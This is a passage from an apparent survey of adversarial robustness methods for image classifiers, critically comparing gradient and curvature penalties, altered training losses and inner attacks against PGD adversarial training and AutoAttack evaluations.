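With the score as the two-pixel model's only output, the right-hand side is 1.34 for the small weights and 18.0 for the large ones. Both exceed the true worst losses because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. A deep network's slopes can change between the clean image and the attacked one. When they do, the left-hand side is only an estimate of the adversarial loss, and the true loss can exceed the bound.

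Wu and Li also expected the full penalty to be too strong, so they multiplied it by an adjustable factor, which weakens the guarantee further. In their experiments, the penalised loss still exceeded the loss under a PGD attack. They trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, and the penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 70.3% to 88.7%. The attack budget was 0.03, a tenth of the usual budget for MNIST. The comparison included no adversarially trained network, so the experiment supports the penalty as an improvement on ordinary training but not as an addition to PGD adversarial training.

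### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, took a network that had finished ordinary training and continued training it with a Frobenius penalty. This suits existing networks, and in their tests it gave slightly better accuracy than using the penalty from the start. They justified it with an approximate lower bound on the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

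$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\text{gap between the correct logit and its nearest rival}}{\sqrt{2}\;\|J(x)\|_F}$$

This bound also uses a linear approximation at x. Another part of Jakubovitz and Giryes's argument, based on the mean value theorem, involves the Jacobian at some unknown point between the clean and perturbed images, but training penalises it only at the clean images. They found that penalising it there worked best in practice, but could not explain why.

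Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, moves towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the decision changes. The table gives the average length of the resulting perturbation as a percentage of the image's own length, so higher is better for the defender:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.67% | 1.21% | 0.61% |
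| Adversarial training | 22.38% | 1.23% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.24% | 3.42% | 1.55% |
| Both | 36.29% | 6.03% | 3.34% |

The combination looks impressive, but its adversarial training was not PGD adversarial training. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed perturbed images into the training batches. They describe the procedure for their MNIST experiments, where they generated the images with DeepFool. Raising the share of perturbed images from 10% to 50% reduced the average DeepFool perturbation from 23.73% to 18.74%, below the 20.67% of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, this adversarial training achieved almost nothing by itself. Mądry and colleagues trained successfully on adversarial images alone, so Jakubovitz and Giryes were using a weak baseline.

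DeepFool can also miss perturbations shorter than the ones it finds, so its averages are upper bounds on the true distances. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm at clean images by a factor of 4.4 but increased the DeepFool distance by a factor of only 1.7. Much of the reduction in the norm probably came from smaller logits.

The other two attacks are even less informative about PGD. The combination did best against the first, a single signed gradient step, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The second, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), repeatedly changes the most influential pixel. The Jacobian penalty did best against it on CIFAR-10, but a penalty on the loss gradient did better on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attributed this to a mismatch in distance measures, since their penalty targets the Euclidean length of a perturbation and JSMA is designed to change as few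 pixels as possible.

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) later trained a CIFAR-10 network with double backpropagation. It kept 28.3% accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255, but 0.05% under five steps of PGD and 0% under ten. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than an ordinary network's, so a stronger penalty might have done better. The result is therefore better evidence that one-step attacks can be misleading than that gradient penalties fail in general.

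### Training gradients to look like images

Researchers had noticed that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks vaguely resemble the input image, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether the relationship also works in reverse, so that training a network to produce image-like gradients would make it robust. Their method, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (JARN), uses "Jacobian" for the gradient of the loss rather than the full table of logit slopes. A training step goes like this:

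1. Add uniform random noise to the image, then compute the classification loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Pass the gradient through a small adaptor layer, which converts it to the range of pixel values found in images.
3. Give both this picture and the real image to a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell them apart.
4. Update the classifier to lower its classification loss and fool the discriminator at the same time. Update the adaptor to help fool it, and from time to time update the discriminator to improve its judgement.

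The "adversarial" in JARN's name refers to this contest between networks. Plain JARN does not train on adversarial examples. Chan and colleagues used it only in the last quarter of training.

The theoretical argument for JARN is weak. It relies on an earlier result that a network's approximate distance to its decision boundary is at most the alignment between gradient and image, plus another term. Better alignment therefore raises an upper bound on robustness, but does not necessarily make the network more robust.

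Chan and colleagues tested JARN by itself and together with one-step adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean | One step | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| JARN with one-step training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
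| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

Plain JARN's accuracy was still falling quickly when the attack stopped at 20 steps. Croce and Hein retrained it with the released code and measured 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. APGD with cross-entropy alone was enough to lower accuracy to 2.06%.

Chan and colleagues checked JARN for gradient masking by attacking it with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. Accuracy was 17.4% under this transfer attack and 15.5% under the direct attack, and they took the difference as evidence that gradient masking did not explain JARN's robustness. But transferred examples are usually much weaker than a direct attack, so such a small difference suggests that the direct attack was performing badly.

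The network Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 93.79%, which matches plain JARN and not JARN combined with one-step adversarial training. Their result therefore does not refute the claim for the combined version. But that version's lead over PGD adversarial training shrank from 4.6 points under five attack steps to 4.5 under ten and 0.8 under twenty. Between ten and twenty steps, its accuracy fell by 5.1 points and the baseline's by 1.4, so a longer attack would probably have reversed the order.

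One-step training had almost no robustness on its own, and adding JARN appeared to fix this. The combination took 294 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 704 for PGD adversarial training, so it may be a faster substitute. However, Chan and colleagues did not test whether adding JARN to PGD adversarial training improves it.

The JARN paper makes an even stronger claim for MNIST, reporting that plain JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The best MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 93.96%. Croce and Hein did not test JARN on MNIST, but its collapse on CIFAR-10 leaves little reason to trust the 98.1% figure.

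### Penalising curvature

If a gradient penalty fails because the loss is curved, a designer can penalise the curvature directly. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) began by measuring how adversarial training affects curvature. They computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced its largest eigenvalues.

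The same fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under one gradient step but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. When the loss surface is nearly linear, the first gradient points in about the right direction, so further steps add little.

A one-dimensional case shows why curvature also matters for robustness. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the classifier errs, its slope at the image is a, and its curvature is ν. The distance to the error is then

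$$r \;=\; \frac{a}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{a^2}}-1\right)$$

When a and c are both 1, the distance is 1 for a straight line, 0.5 for a curvature of 4 and 0.33 for a curvature of 12. The slope at the image is the same in all three cases, so a gradient penalty cannot distinguish them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

Their Curvature Regularization (CURE) penalises the change in the gradient over a short distance h in a direction z:

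$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|_2^2$$

Checking every direction would take too much computation, so CURE concentrates on directions of high curvature, which tend to lie close to the gradient. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the distance h has to be large enough to reach the next piece, where the slope may change sharply. In the rescaled two-pixel model, the l1 norm of the loss gradient is 0.0004 at the clean image and about 60 at the attacked one, and a penalty on the change in gradient can detect this difference if h is large enough.

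Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used CURE in place of adversarial training, and their own results already had it behind:

| Network (budget 8/255, CIFAR-10) | Adversarial training, 20-step PGD | CURE, 20-step PGD | CURE, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.7% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Wide ResNet | 45.8% | 41.4% | 38.50% |

In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation, CURE lost 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as the three points Mądry's network lost, so CURE's original evaluation was reasonably accurate. Its robustness is real, and CURE needs less computing time than PGD adversarial training, but it does not beat that baseline.

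### Penalising departures from a straight line

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, by Qin and colleagues, extends the idea from one direction to the whole permitted region. Its local linearity measure is the largest error that the straight-line estimate makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\,L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\,\right|$$

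For the two-pixel model with large weights, γ is about 6, almost all of the loss that the gradient failed to predict. Adding this error to the estimate gives a bound that holds for every permitted perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x) + |\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

This bound uses γ to account for the error in a linear approximation of the loss, whereas Wu and Li's bound assumes that the loss is nearly linear. For a deep network, however, a gradient search can only find a lower estimate of γ, so training with this estimate remains a heuristic defence.

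Local linearity regularisation (LLR) keeps an inner attack but uses it to find the perturbation where the straight-line estimate is least accurate. The weight update then lowers a weighted sum of the three terms on the right-hand side, using that perturbation for δ. Qin and colleagues chose this target after measuring γ during PGD adversarial training. It was around 10 with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Weak inner attacks therefore led to a more curved loss surface, and penalising the curvature allowed them to train with fewer attack steps.

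They compared LLR with retrained versions of its rivals on the same wide ResNet, with softplus activations and a budget of 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

PGD adversarial training scored 1.5 points higher than LLR under the weak attack but three points lower under the strongest, so testing with only the weak attack would have made it look like the better defence.

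Croce and Hein measured 52.84% robust accuracy for the LLR network, the one case in which AutoAttack did not get below the reported figure. This was mainly because Qin and colleagues had attacked their own network harder than AutoAttack does. They targeted every wrong class using the difference between logits, in what Croce and Hein counted as 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The straighter loss surface probably also made the reported figure more accurate, by giving attacks reliable gradients. Between the weakest and strongest attacks in the table, LLR lost 3.6 points and PGD adversarial training lost 8.2.

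LLR's three-point lead over PGD adversarial training is better supported than most gains in this literature, because both methods used the same network and were tested against the same heavy attack. It is less clear that the baseline was trained well. The early-stopped PGD network that matched TRADES also scored slightly higher than LLR under AutoAttack, although it is two and a half times as wide. A fair test would need an early-stopped PGD baseline of LLR's size.

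On ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy for LLR under an untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for their network with PGD adversarial training alone. LLR training was also five times faster. The seven-point gap is too large to be chance, even with only 1,000 test images, but the attack did not target each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, adding that step lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for PGD adversarial training and 2.1 points for LLR, so the ImageNet scores are probably too high for both networks, but the ranking may well be right.

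## Changed training losses and changed inner attacks

Local linearity regularisation added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss. Some other defences replaced cross-entropy with a loss on the positions of an image's features, and others replaced the PGD inner attack with another way of making training images.

### A fixed centre for each class

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by pushing its features further out. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argued that this spreads the training images thinly over the feature space. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues hoped to make better use of the available data by packing each class's features tightly together.

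Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss gives each class y a fixed point μ_y and penalises the squared distance from that point to the image's feature vector z:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

The centres are computed before training and stay fixed. They all have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and point in directions as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two centres is about 96 degrees and the squared distance between them is 222. The trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre.

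Tight clusters of clean images do not guarantee robustness, because they do not limit how far a small change to the pixels can move the features. An attacker only needs to move the features closer to another centre.

To combine the loss with adversarial training, Pang and colleagues trained on images from a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. They tried both an untargeted inner attack and one aimed at a particular wrong class. All four networks below are ResNet-32s trained on CIFAR-10, tested with 50 steps of untargeted PGD:

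| Inner attack and loss | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
| Targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |

At the budget used in training, the better MMC network beats the better cross-entropy network by only 1.1 points. The 29-point gain in the bottom right corner is hard to believe. That network lost 8.4 points when the budget doubled, while its cross-entropy counterpart lost 31.8. Mosbach and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks specifically for 16/255, and the best kept 10.5% accuracy under a thorough attack.

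### Attacking the centres directly

The logits of an MMC network come from the distances to the centres. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap that makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. (They define the logits as negative distances, without squaring them, but the centres are only about 15 apart, so −200 fits squared distances.)

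Dividing the logits by a large constant helped a little, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax altogether. For each wrong class i in turn, their attack searched for the permitted image x′ that minimises

$$\|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

where g is the part of the network that computes the features. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. The network they attacked was apparently one without adversarial training.

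Tramèr and colleagues state that the original evaluation included no adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues describe an untargeted one, which moved the features away from the correct centre, and a targeted one, which moved them towards one wrong centre. Neither attack was adequate. The untargeted attack can raise the loss without changing the decision. If the correct centre is at (10, 0), for example, moving the features from there to (14, 0) raises the loss from 0 to 8 but also moves them away from the other centres. The targeted attack has a sound objective, but aiming at one class misses images that are vulnerable only towards another. Against an MMC network without adversarial training, these attacks left accuracies of 24.8% and 26.6%.

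Pang and colleagues also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Accuracy was 57% with 128 random samples per step, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. They described these scores as converging to the white-box result and took this as evidence against masked gradients. But the white-box attack was also weak and gave an accuracy that was far too high, so the agreement between the two attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

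Croce and Hein also tested a larger MMC network, a ResNet-110 trained without adversarial training, which had a claimed accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy under attack fell from 89.48% to 0.00% when the attack's loss changed from cross-entropy to targeted DLR. Square Attack left accuracy at 35.82%, which is above the claimed figure, so using it as the only check would not have shown that the claim was too high.

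The network that combined MMC with PGD adversarial training fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%, a drop of 11.5 points, compared with three for Mądry's network. The MMC network's remaining robustness is real, but probably no greater than adversarial training alone would have given it. Croce and Hein did not test the matching cross-entropy network, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 53.9%. If that network also lost three points, it would be about seven points ahead of the MMC version.

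### Prototypes and triplets

Mustafa and colleagues' prototype conformity loss, also from 2019, pulls an image's features towards a prototype for its class and pushes them away from the prototypes of other classes. The network learns these prototypes during training, whereas MMC fixes its centres in advance. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a prototype conformity network from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. The loss either cancelled nearly all the benefit of PGD adversarial training, if the network had been through it, or failed as a substitute for it.

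On this network, accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy fell from 17.04% to 4.39% when the step size increased from a tenth of the perturbation budget to twice the budget. Accuracy under Square Attack was 33.91%, again close to the original claim.

Metric learning, which Mao and colleagues applied to adversarial training in 2019, held up much better. They added a triplet loss that pulls the features of an adversarial image towards those of a clean image from the same class and away from those of another class. Their network's robust accuracy fell from 50.03% to 47.41% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was also similar under the individual attacks, at 49.65% for cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 47.44% for the targeted DLR version, so there is little sign of masked gradients.

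The metric learning network has the same wide ResNet architecture as Mądry's and scores 3.4 points higher under the same test. Few components in this literature have a result this good. But early stopping raised PGD adversarial training alone to 53.42% on a wider network, so a difference in the training recipe, rather than the triplet loss, could explain a gain of this size.

### Feature scattering

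Feature scattering replaces the inner attack. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid label leaking, a problem that arises when the perturbation depends too predictably on the correct label. The network can then learn to read the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture. They also thought that pushing every image towards the decision boundary distorted the training data. Their inner attack uses no labels and perturbs a whole batch of images together:

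1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the network's output vector before the softmax for every clean and every perturbed image. Set the cost c_ij of matching clean image i to perturbed image j to one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the clean images to the perturbed ones, allowing fractional matches T_ij. The total cost is the optimal transport distance:

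$$D \;=\; \min_{T}\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

4. Take one signed gradient step, as large as the whole budget, that raises D, and project the images back into the permitted region.
5. Train on the resulting images with cross-entropy and their original labels, softened by label smoothing of 0.5.

This distance is a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a batch has one cat and one dog, and the perturbations give each the other's features, so the classifier gets both wrong. The optimal matching pairs the clean cat with the perturbed dog and the clean dog with the perturbed cat, so D is zero. Maximising D therefore leads the search away from the most damaging result for this batch.

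Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD on the difference between logits, the loss by Carlini and Wagner. Their own network with standard PGD adversarial training kept 45.4%. They credited the gain to the new inner attack after comparing it with other ways of making the training images, with all other settings unchanged:

| Training images | Clean | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | Logit difference, 100 steps |
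|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Perturbed using the correct label | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Feature scattering, each image matched only to itself | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature scattering, optimal transport | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The first row's result is suspicious because the network was trained on random noise rather than attacks, yet it seemed to keep 18% to 30% accuracy when attacked. Label smoothing is the likely cause, because short PGD attacks had also overstated the robustness of Summers and Dinneen's label-smoothed network. Every network in the table used the same heavy smoothing, so the other rows may be inflated too.

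A second warning sign is in the last row, where switching the 100-step attack from cross-entropy to the logit difference lowered accuracy by eight points, whereas the PGD-trained baseline scored 0.6 points higher after the switch. On CIFAR-100, the same switch lowered feature scattering's accuracy from 46.2% to 30.6%. On SVHN, going from 20 to 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD lowered its accuracy by 10.9 points and the baseline's by 1.9. Croce and Hein did not test the CIFAR-100 and SVHN networks, so the claims for those datasets still rest on Zhang and Wang's own attacks.

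To rule out masked gradients, Zhang and Wang attacked their network with examples made on two other networks. Its accuracy was 88.7% against 100-step examples from an undefended network and 81.0% against those from a separately trained copy of itself. As with JARN, such a transfer test could not establish whether the gradients were masked.

### Interpolated, bilateral and sensible training

Haichao Zhang, the first author of the feature scattering paper, also worked on two related methods. Bilateral adversarial training, which he and Wang proposed in 2019, perturbs the label as well as the image, shifting part of the label's weight from the correct class to the wrong ones. Adversarial interpolation training, by Zhang and Xu, pairs each image with another, perturbs the first within the budget so that its features approach those of the second, and adjusts the label to match.

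Kim and Wang's sensible adversarial learning keeps a PGD-style search but limits how far the search can raise the loss, to avoid training on images that the network already gets badly wrong. Training on such images might harm clean accuracy.

All these methods are alternatives to the PGD inner attack, so the fair comparison is with PGD adversarial training on a similar network. Sensible adversarial learning used the same architecture as Mądry's network, and the others used a slightly shallower wide ResNet. Croce and Hein tested two versions of bilateral training:

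| Training method | Clean | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral, first network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |

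Every method was claimed to beat PGD adversarial training by at least ten points, but scored at least seven points below it under AutoAttack. The networks are still somewhat robust, but each change to the inner attack reduced their robustness.

Clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls from each row to the next. Parametric noise injection had the same two effects, and a weaker inner attack is the probable cause in both cases.

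This probably has more to do with the direction of the step in feature scattering than with the number of steps. Fast adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues proposed in 2020, also takes a single step from a random start, but in the direction that raises the ordinary classification loss. It still reached 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack on a smaller network, ResNet-18.

### Reading the gaps between attacks

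Feature scattering scored 64.42% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 37.29% under the targeted DLR version. Both attacks follow the gradient of the same network within the same budget, so the first one missed adversarial examples on more than a quarter of the test images. Croce and Hein's comparisons make it possible to split this gap into parts. The first three columns below come from untargeted Auto-PGD with five random starts, and the last from attacks on nine wrong classes in turn:

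| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | DLR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 45% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 56% | 44% | 45% | 44% |
| Feature scattering | 62% | 52% | 49% | 37% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69% | 64% | 49% | 38% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 55% | 53% | 48% | 36% |
| Bilateral, first network | 57% | 55% | 40% | 34% |
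| Bilateral, second network | 68% | 64% | 37% | 30% |

Mądry's network scores nearly the same in every column. For the MMC network, almost the whole drop comes from replacing cross-entropy as the attack's loss. The plain logit difference works as well as DLR, and targeting individual classes adds about one point to the drop. This pattern is consistent with logits so far apart that the softmax saturates, a problem that any loss without a softmax avoids.

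The other five networks keep losing accuracy after the attacker stops using cross-entropy, so they must have a different fault. Label smoothing suggests one. With a smoothing of 0.5 and ten classes, the training target is typically 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. At those probabilities the cross-entropy gradient is far from zero, but it gives all nine wrong classes equal weight. The correct logit is 2.4 higher than each of the others, so an attack that raises all nine by 1 fails, whereas one that uses the same budget to raise a single wrong logit by 2.5 succeeds.

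The plain logit difference uses whichever wrong class currently scores highest. If the wrong classes are nearly tied, the highest one can change from step to step, so the attack keeps changing direction. DLR partly avoids this because its denominator rewards a low score for the third-highest class, which helps one wrong class pull away from the rest. On the second bilateral network, the logit difference did 21 points worse than DLR. Targeting each wrong class separately removes the problem completely.

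Soft labels are probably not the whole explanation. Sensible adversarial learning changes the inner attack, not the labels, and its network still loses 12 points between the last two columns.

The results for different step sizes also point to a rough loss surface. On the first bilateral network, ordinary PGD with the DLR loss left 61.40% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the budget and 38.23% with steps of twice the budget. On Mądry's network, the larger steps made the attack slightly weaker. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the surface unsuitable for following gradients, and that PGD with huge steps then works better because it resembles a random search.

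Square Attack would have exposed only some of these networks. It beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on adversarial interpolation, the second bilateral network and feature scattering, where it reduced robust accuracy to 59.12%, compared with 64.42% for Auto-PGD. It did worse than cross-entropy Auto-PGD on the first bilateral network and sensible adversarial learning, so comparing only these two attacks would not have revealed a problem with either.

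Even the AutoAttack scores for the two bilateral networks are probably too high. The full set of attacks lowered their accuracy by about two points more than the strongest single attack did, compared with only 0.24 points on Mądry's network. Each attack therefore missed adversarial examples that another found, and further attacks may well find more.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training

For asymmetrical adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2020, the flaw lay in the objective of the evaluators' attack. The method trains a separate detector for each class, and detector i gives an image a score h_i that should be high only for members of class i. For a training image of class y, the weight update does two things:

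- It raises the score of detector y on the clean image.
- It lowers the scores of the other detectors on perturbed images, which an inner attack has chosen to make those scores as high as possible.

The method is asymmetrical because no detector trains on perturbed images from its own class. The version called the generative classifier predicts the class with the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it rejects one clean image in twenty.

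Yin and colleagues attacked this classifier by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$\max_{i\neq y}\, h_i(x')$$

Suppose the correct detector gives a score of 5 and two others give 2 and 1. An attack that raises all three scores by 4 increases this loss from 2 to 6, but the correct class still has the highest score, 9 against 6. An attack can therefore maximise this loss without succeeding.

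Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class t and maximised the gap between its score and the highest of the others:

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x')$$

Once the target class was ahead by a small margin, the attack raised h_t to get past the threshold. It ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. Accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 55% to 37%, below that of full PGD adversarial training, even though an attack on this defence must also avoid rejection.

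In a second version, the integrated classifier, an ordinary network predicts the class, and only that class's detector is used to accept or reject the image. The original attack first made the ordinary network misclassify the image and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the incorrect classes, although only the predicted class's detector affected the outcome. An attack with a loss aimed at that detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

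Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand their attacks because its design was simple and its original evaluation mostly careful. They found little reason to think that they had greatly overestimated the defence's accuracy, since doubling the number of steps to 200 and adding ten random restarts lowered it by only one more point. They suspect that the asymmetry itself weakens the defence, because nothing in the training keeps the correct detector's score high when an attacker perturbs the image. Training every detector on perturbed images might make the defence more robust, but they did not test this.

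## Why combined defences keep being broken

Most of the components described so far failed separately, each to an attack built for that defence, but several failed for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues give this reason as a general warning that a network will not resist stronger attacks if the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples.

### The gap left by the inner attack

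For one image, let M be the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, and let A be the loss at the point that the inner attack finds. The attack can fall short of the maximum but never exceed it, so

$$M \;=\; A + G, \qquad G \ge 0$$

where G is the gap. The purpose of PGD adversarial training is to lower M, but each weight update works on A. If the gap is small and stays small, M falls along with A. If an added component widens the gap, A can fall while M rises.

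A classifier for two-pixel images shows how this can leave the combination worse than the baseline. Suppose an image has pixel values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, measured from mid-grey. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and it is right if the score is positive. The loss is minus the score, so a positive loss means an error.

At a budget of 0.4, the worst perturbation lowers the pixels to 0.1 and −0.1. The loss is then −0.1w₁ + 0.1w₂, and training minimises it by putting all the weight on the first pixel. If an added component rounds the second pixel to very fine levels, the pixel's value hardly changes but its gradient becomes zero, so the inner attack moves only the first pixel. The loss under this attack is −0.1w₁ − 0.3w₂, and training puts all the weight on the second pixel.

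| | Weights after training | Loss the inner attack finds (A) | True worst loss (M) | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 and 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| With rounding | 0 and 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Against the inner attack, the combination is more robust than the baseline. But an attacker who uses BPDA can cause an error by moving the second pixel, while no permitted perturbation can cause an error in the baseline. The rounding left that pixel unprotected and also led training to shift the weight onto it.

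In the same way, a deep network can learn to rely on any feature that the inner attack fails to disturb. Many such features are useful on clean images, which would explain why parametric noise injection and feature scattering raised clean accuracy while lowering robustness.

Closing the gap can take much more computation. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step to attack ME-Net, and doing the same in a seven-step inner attack would take 280 gradient computations per batch instead of seven. Their attack on k-WTA uses two million noisy copies of each image, far too many for a training loop.

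### Worse, equal or slightly better

The difference between a combined defence and its baseline has two parts:

$$M_{\text{comb}} - M_{\text{base}} \;=\; (A_{\text{comb}} - A_{\text{base}}) \;+\; (G_{\text{comb}} - G_{\text{base}})$$

A designer who tests with the inner attack, or one close to it, measures only the first bracket. The combination is worse than the baseline when the gap grows by more than A falls. Training can cause this only if the component is in the training loop, as it was for thermometer encoding, ME-Net and k-WTA.

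Adding a component to a finished network does not change the network's weights. Once the attacker differentiates through the component or finds a way around it, the score tends to return to roughly that of the baseline. This happened to PixelDefend and the anti-adversary defence. The score can also fall below the baseline, because the component changes the classifier's input. AID-purifier lowered its network's score on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points.

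Small gains are the hardest to interpret, because the evaluator's attack also misses some adversarial examples. Mixup Inference's remaining 1.4-point gain, for example, could come entirely from the attack missing slightly more of them on the network with Mixup Inference than on the network without it.

### Does the argument hold for components that leave the inner attack intact?

If weak inner attacks cause the damage, components with good gradients should do little harm, and the evidence mostly supports this. Feature denoising layers have exact gradients, and adding them to PGD training made no reliable difference under untargeted attacks. TRADES, whose inner attack maximises the same term that the weight update lowers, kept 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Smooth activation functions give the inner attack better gradients and often raise robust accuracy slightly.

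A better inner attack should also remove the damage. Chen and colleagues' work on pixel discretisation offers some support, but they changed the input format as well as the inner attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute the failure of thermometer encoding to a weak inner attack, and Tramèr and colleagues explain ME-Net's failure the same way, but neither group reports retraining the network against the stronger attack. Their explanation is plausible and fits several defences, but it remains an inference.

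Combined defences can also fail because training lowers the maximum of the wrong loss, in the notation above. In asymmetrical adversarial training, the detectors have no obvious gradient problem, but the correct class's detector was never trained on perturbed images, so even a perfect inner attack would have left it unprotected.

### The surveys of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences in nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, with a success rate of 45% on MNIST. The other two defences were Mądry's PGD adversarial training and cascade adversarial training.

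Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues describe six themes that recur in their attacks. The table restates these themes as weaknesses in the original work. Most of the defences illustrate more than one theme.

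| Weakness | Defences that illustrate it |
|---|---|
| The attack did not target the full defence | 7 |
| The attack did not concentrate on the parts that mattered | 6 |
| The attack's objective was harder to optimise than necessary | 6 |
| A higher loss did not reliably mean a more successful attack | 5 |
| The search used an unsuitable method or poor settings | 5 |
| Adversarial training used a weak inner attack | 3 |

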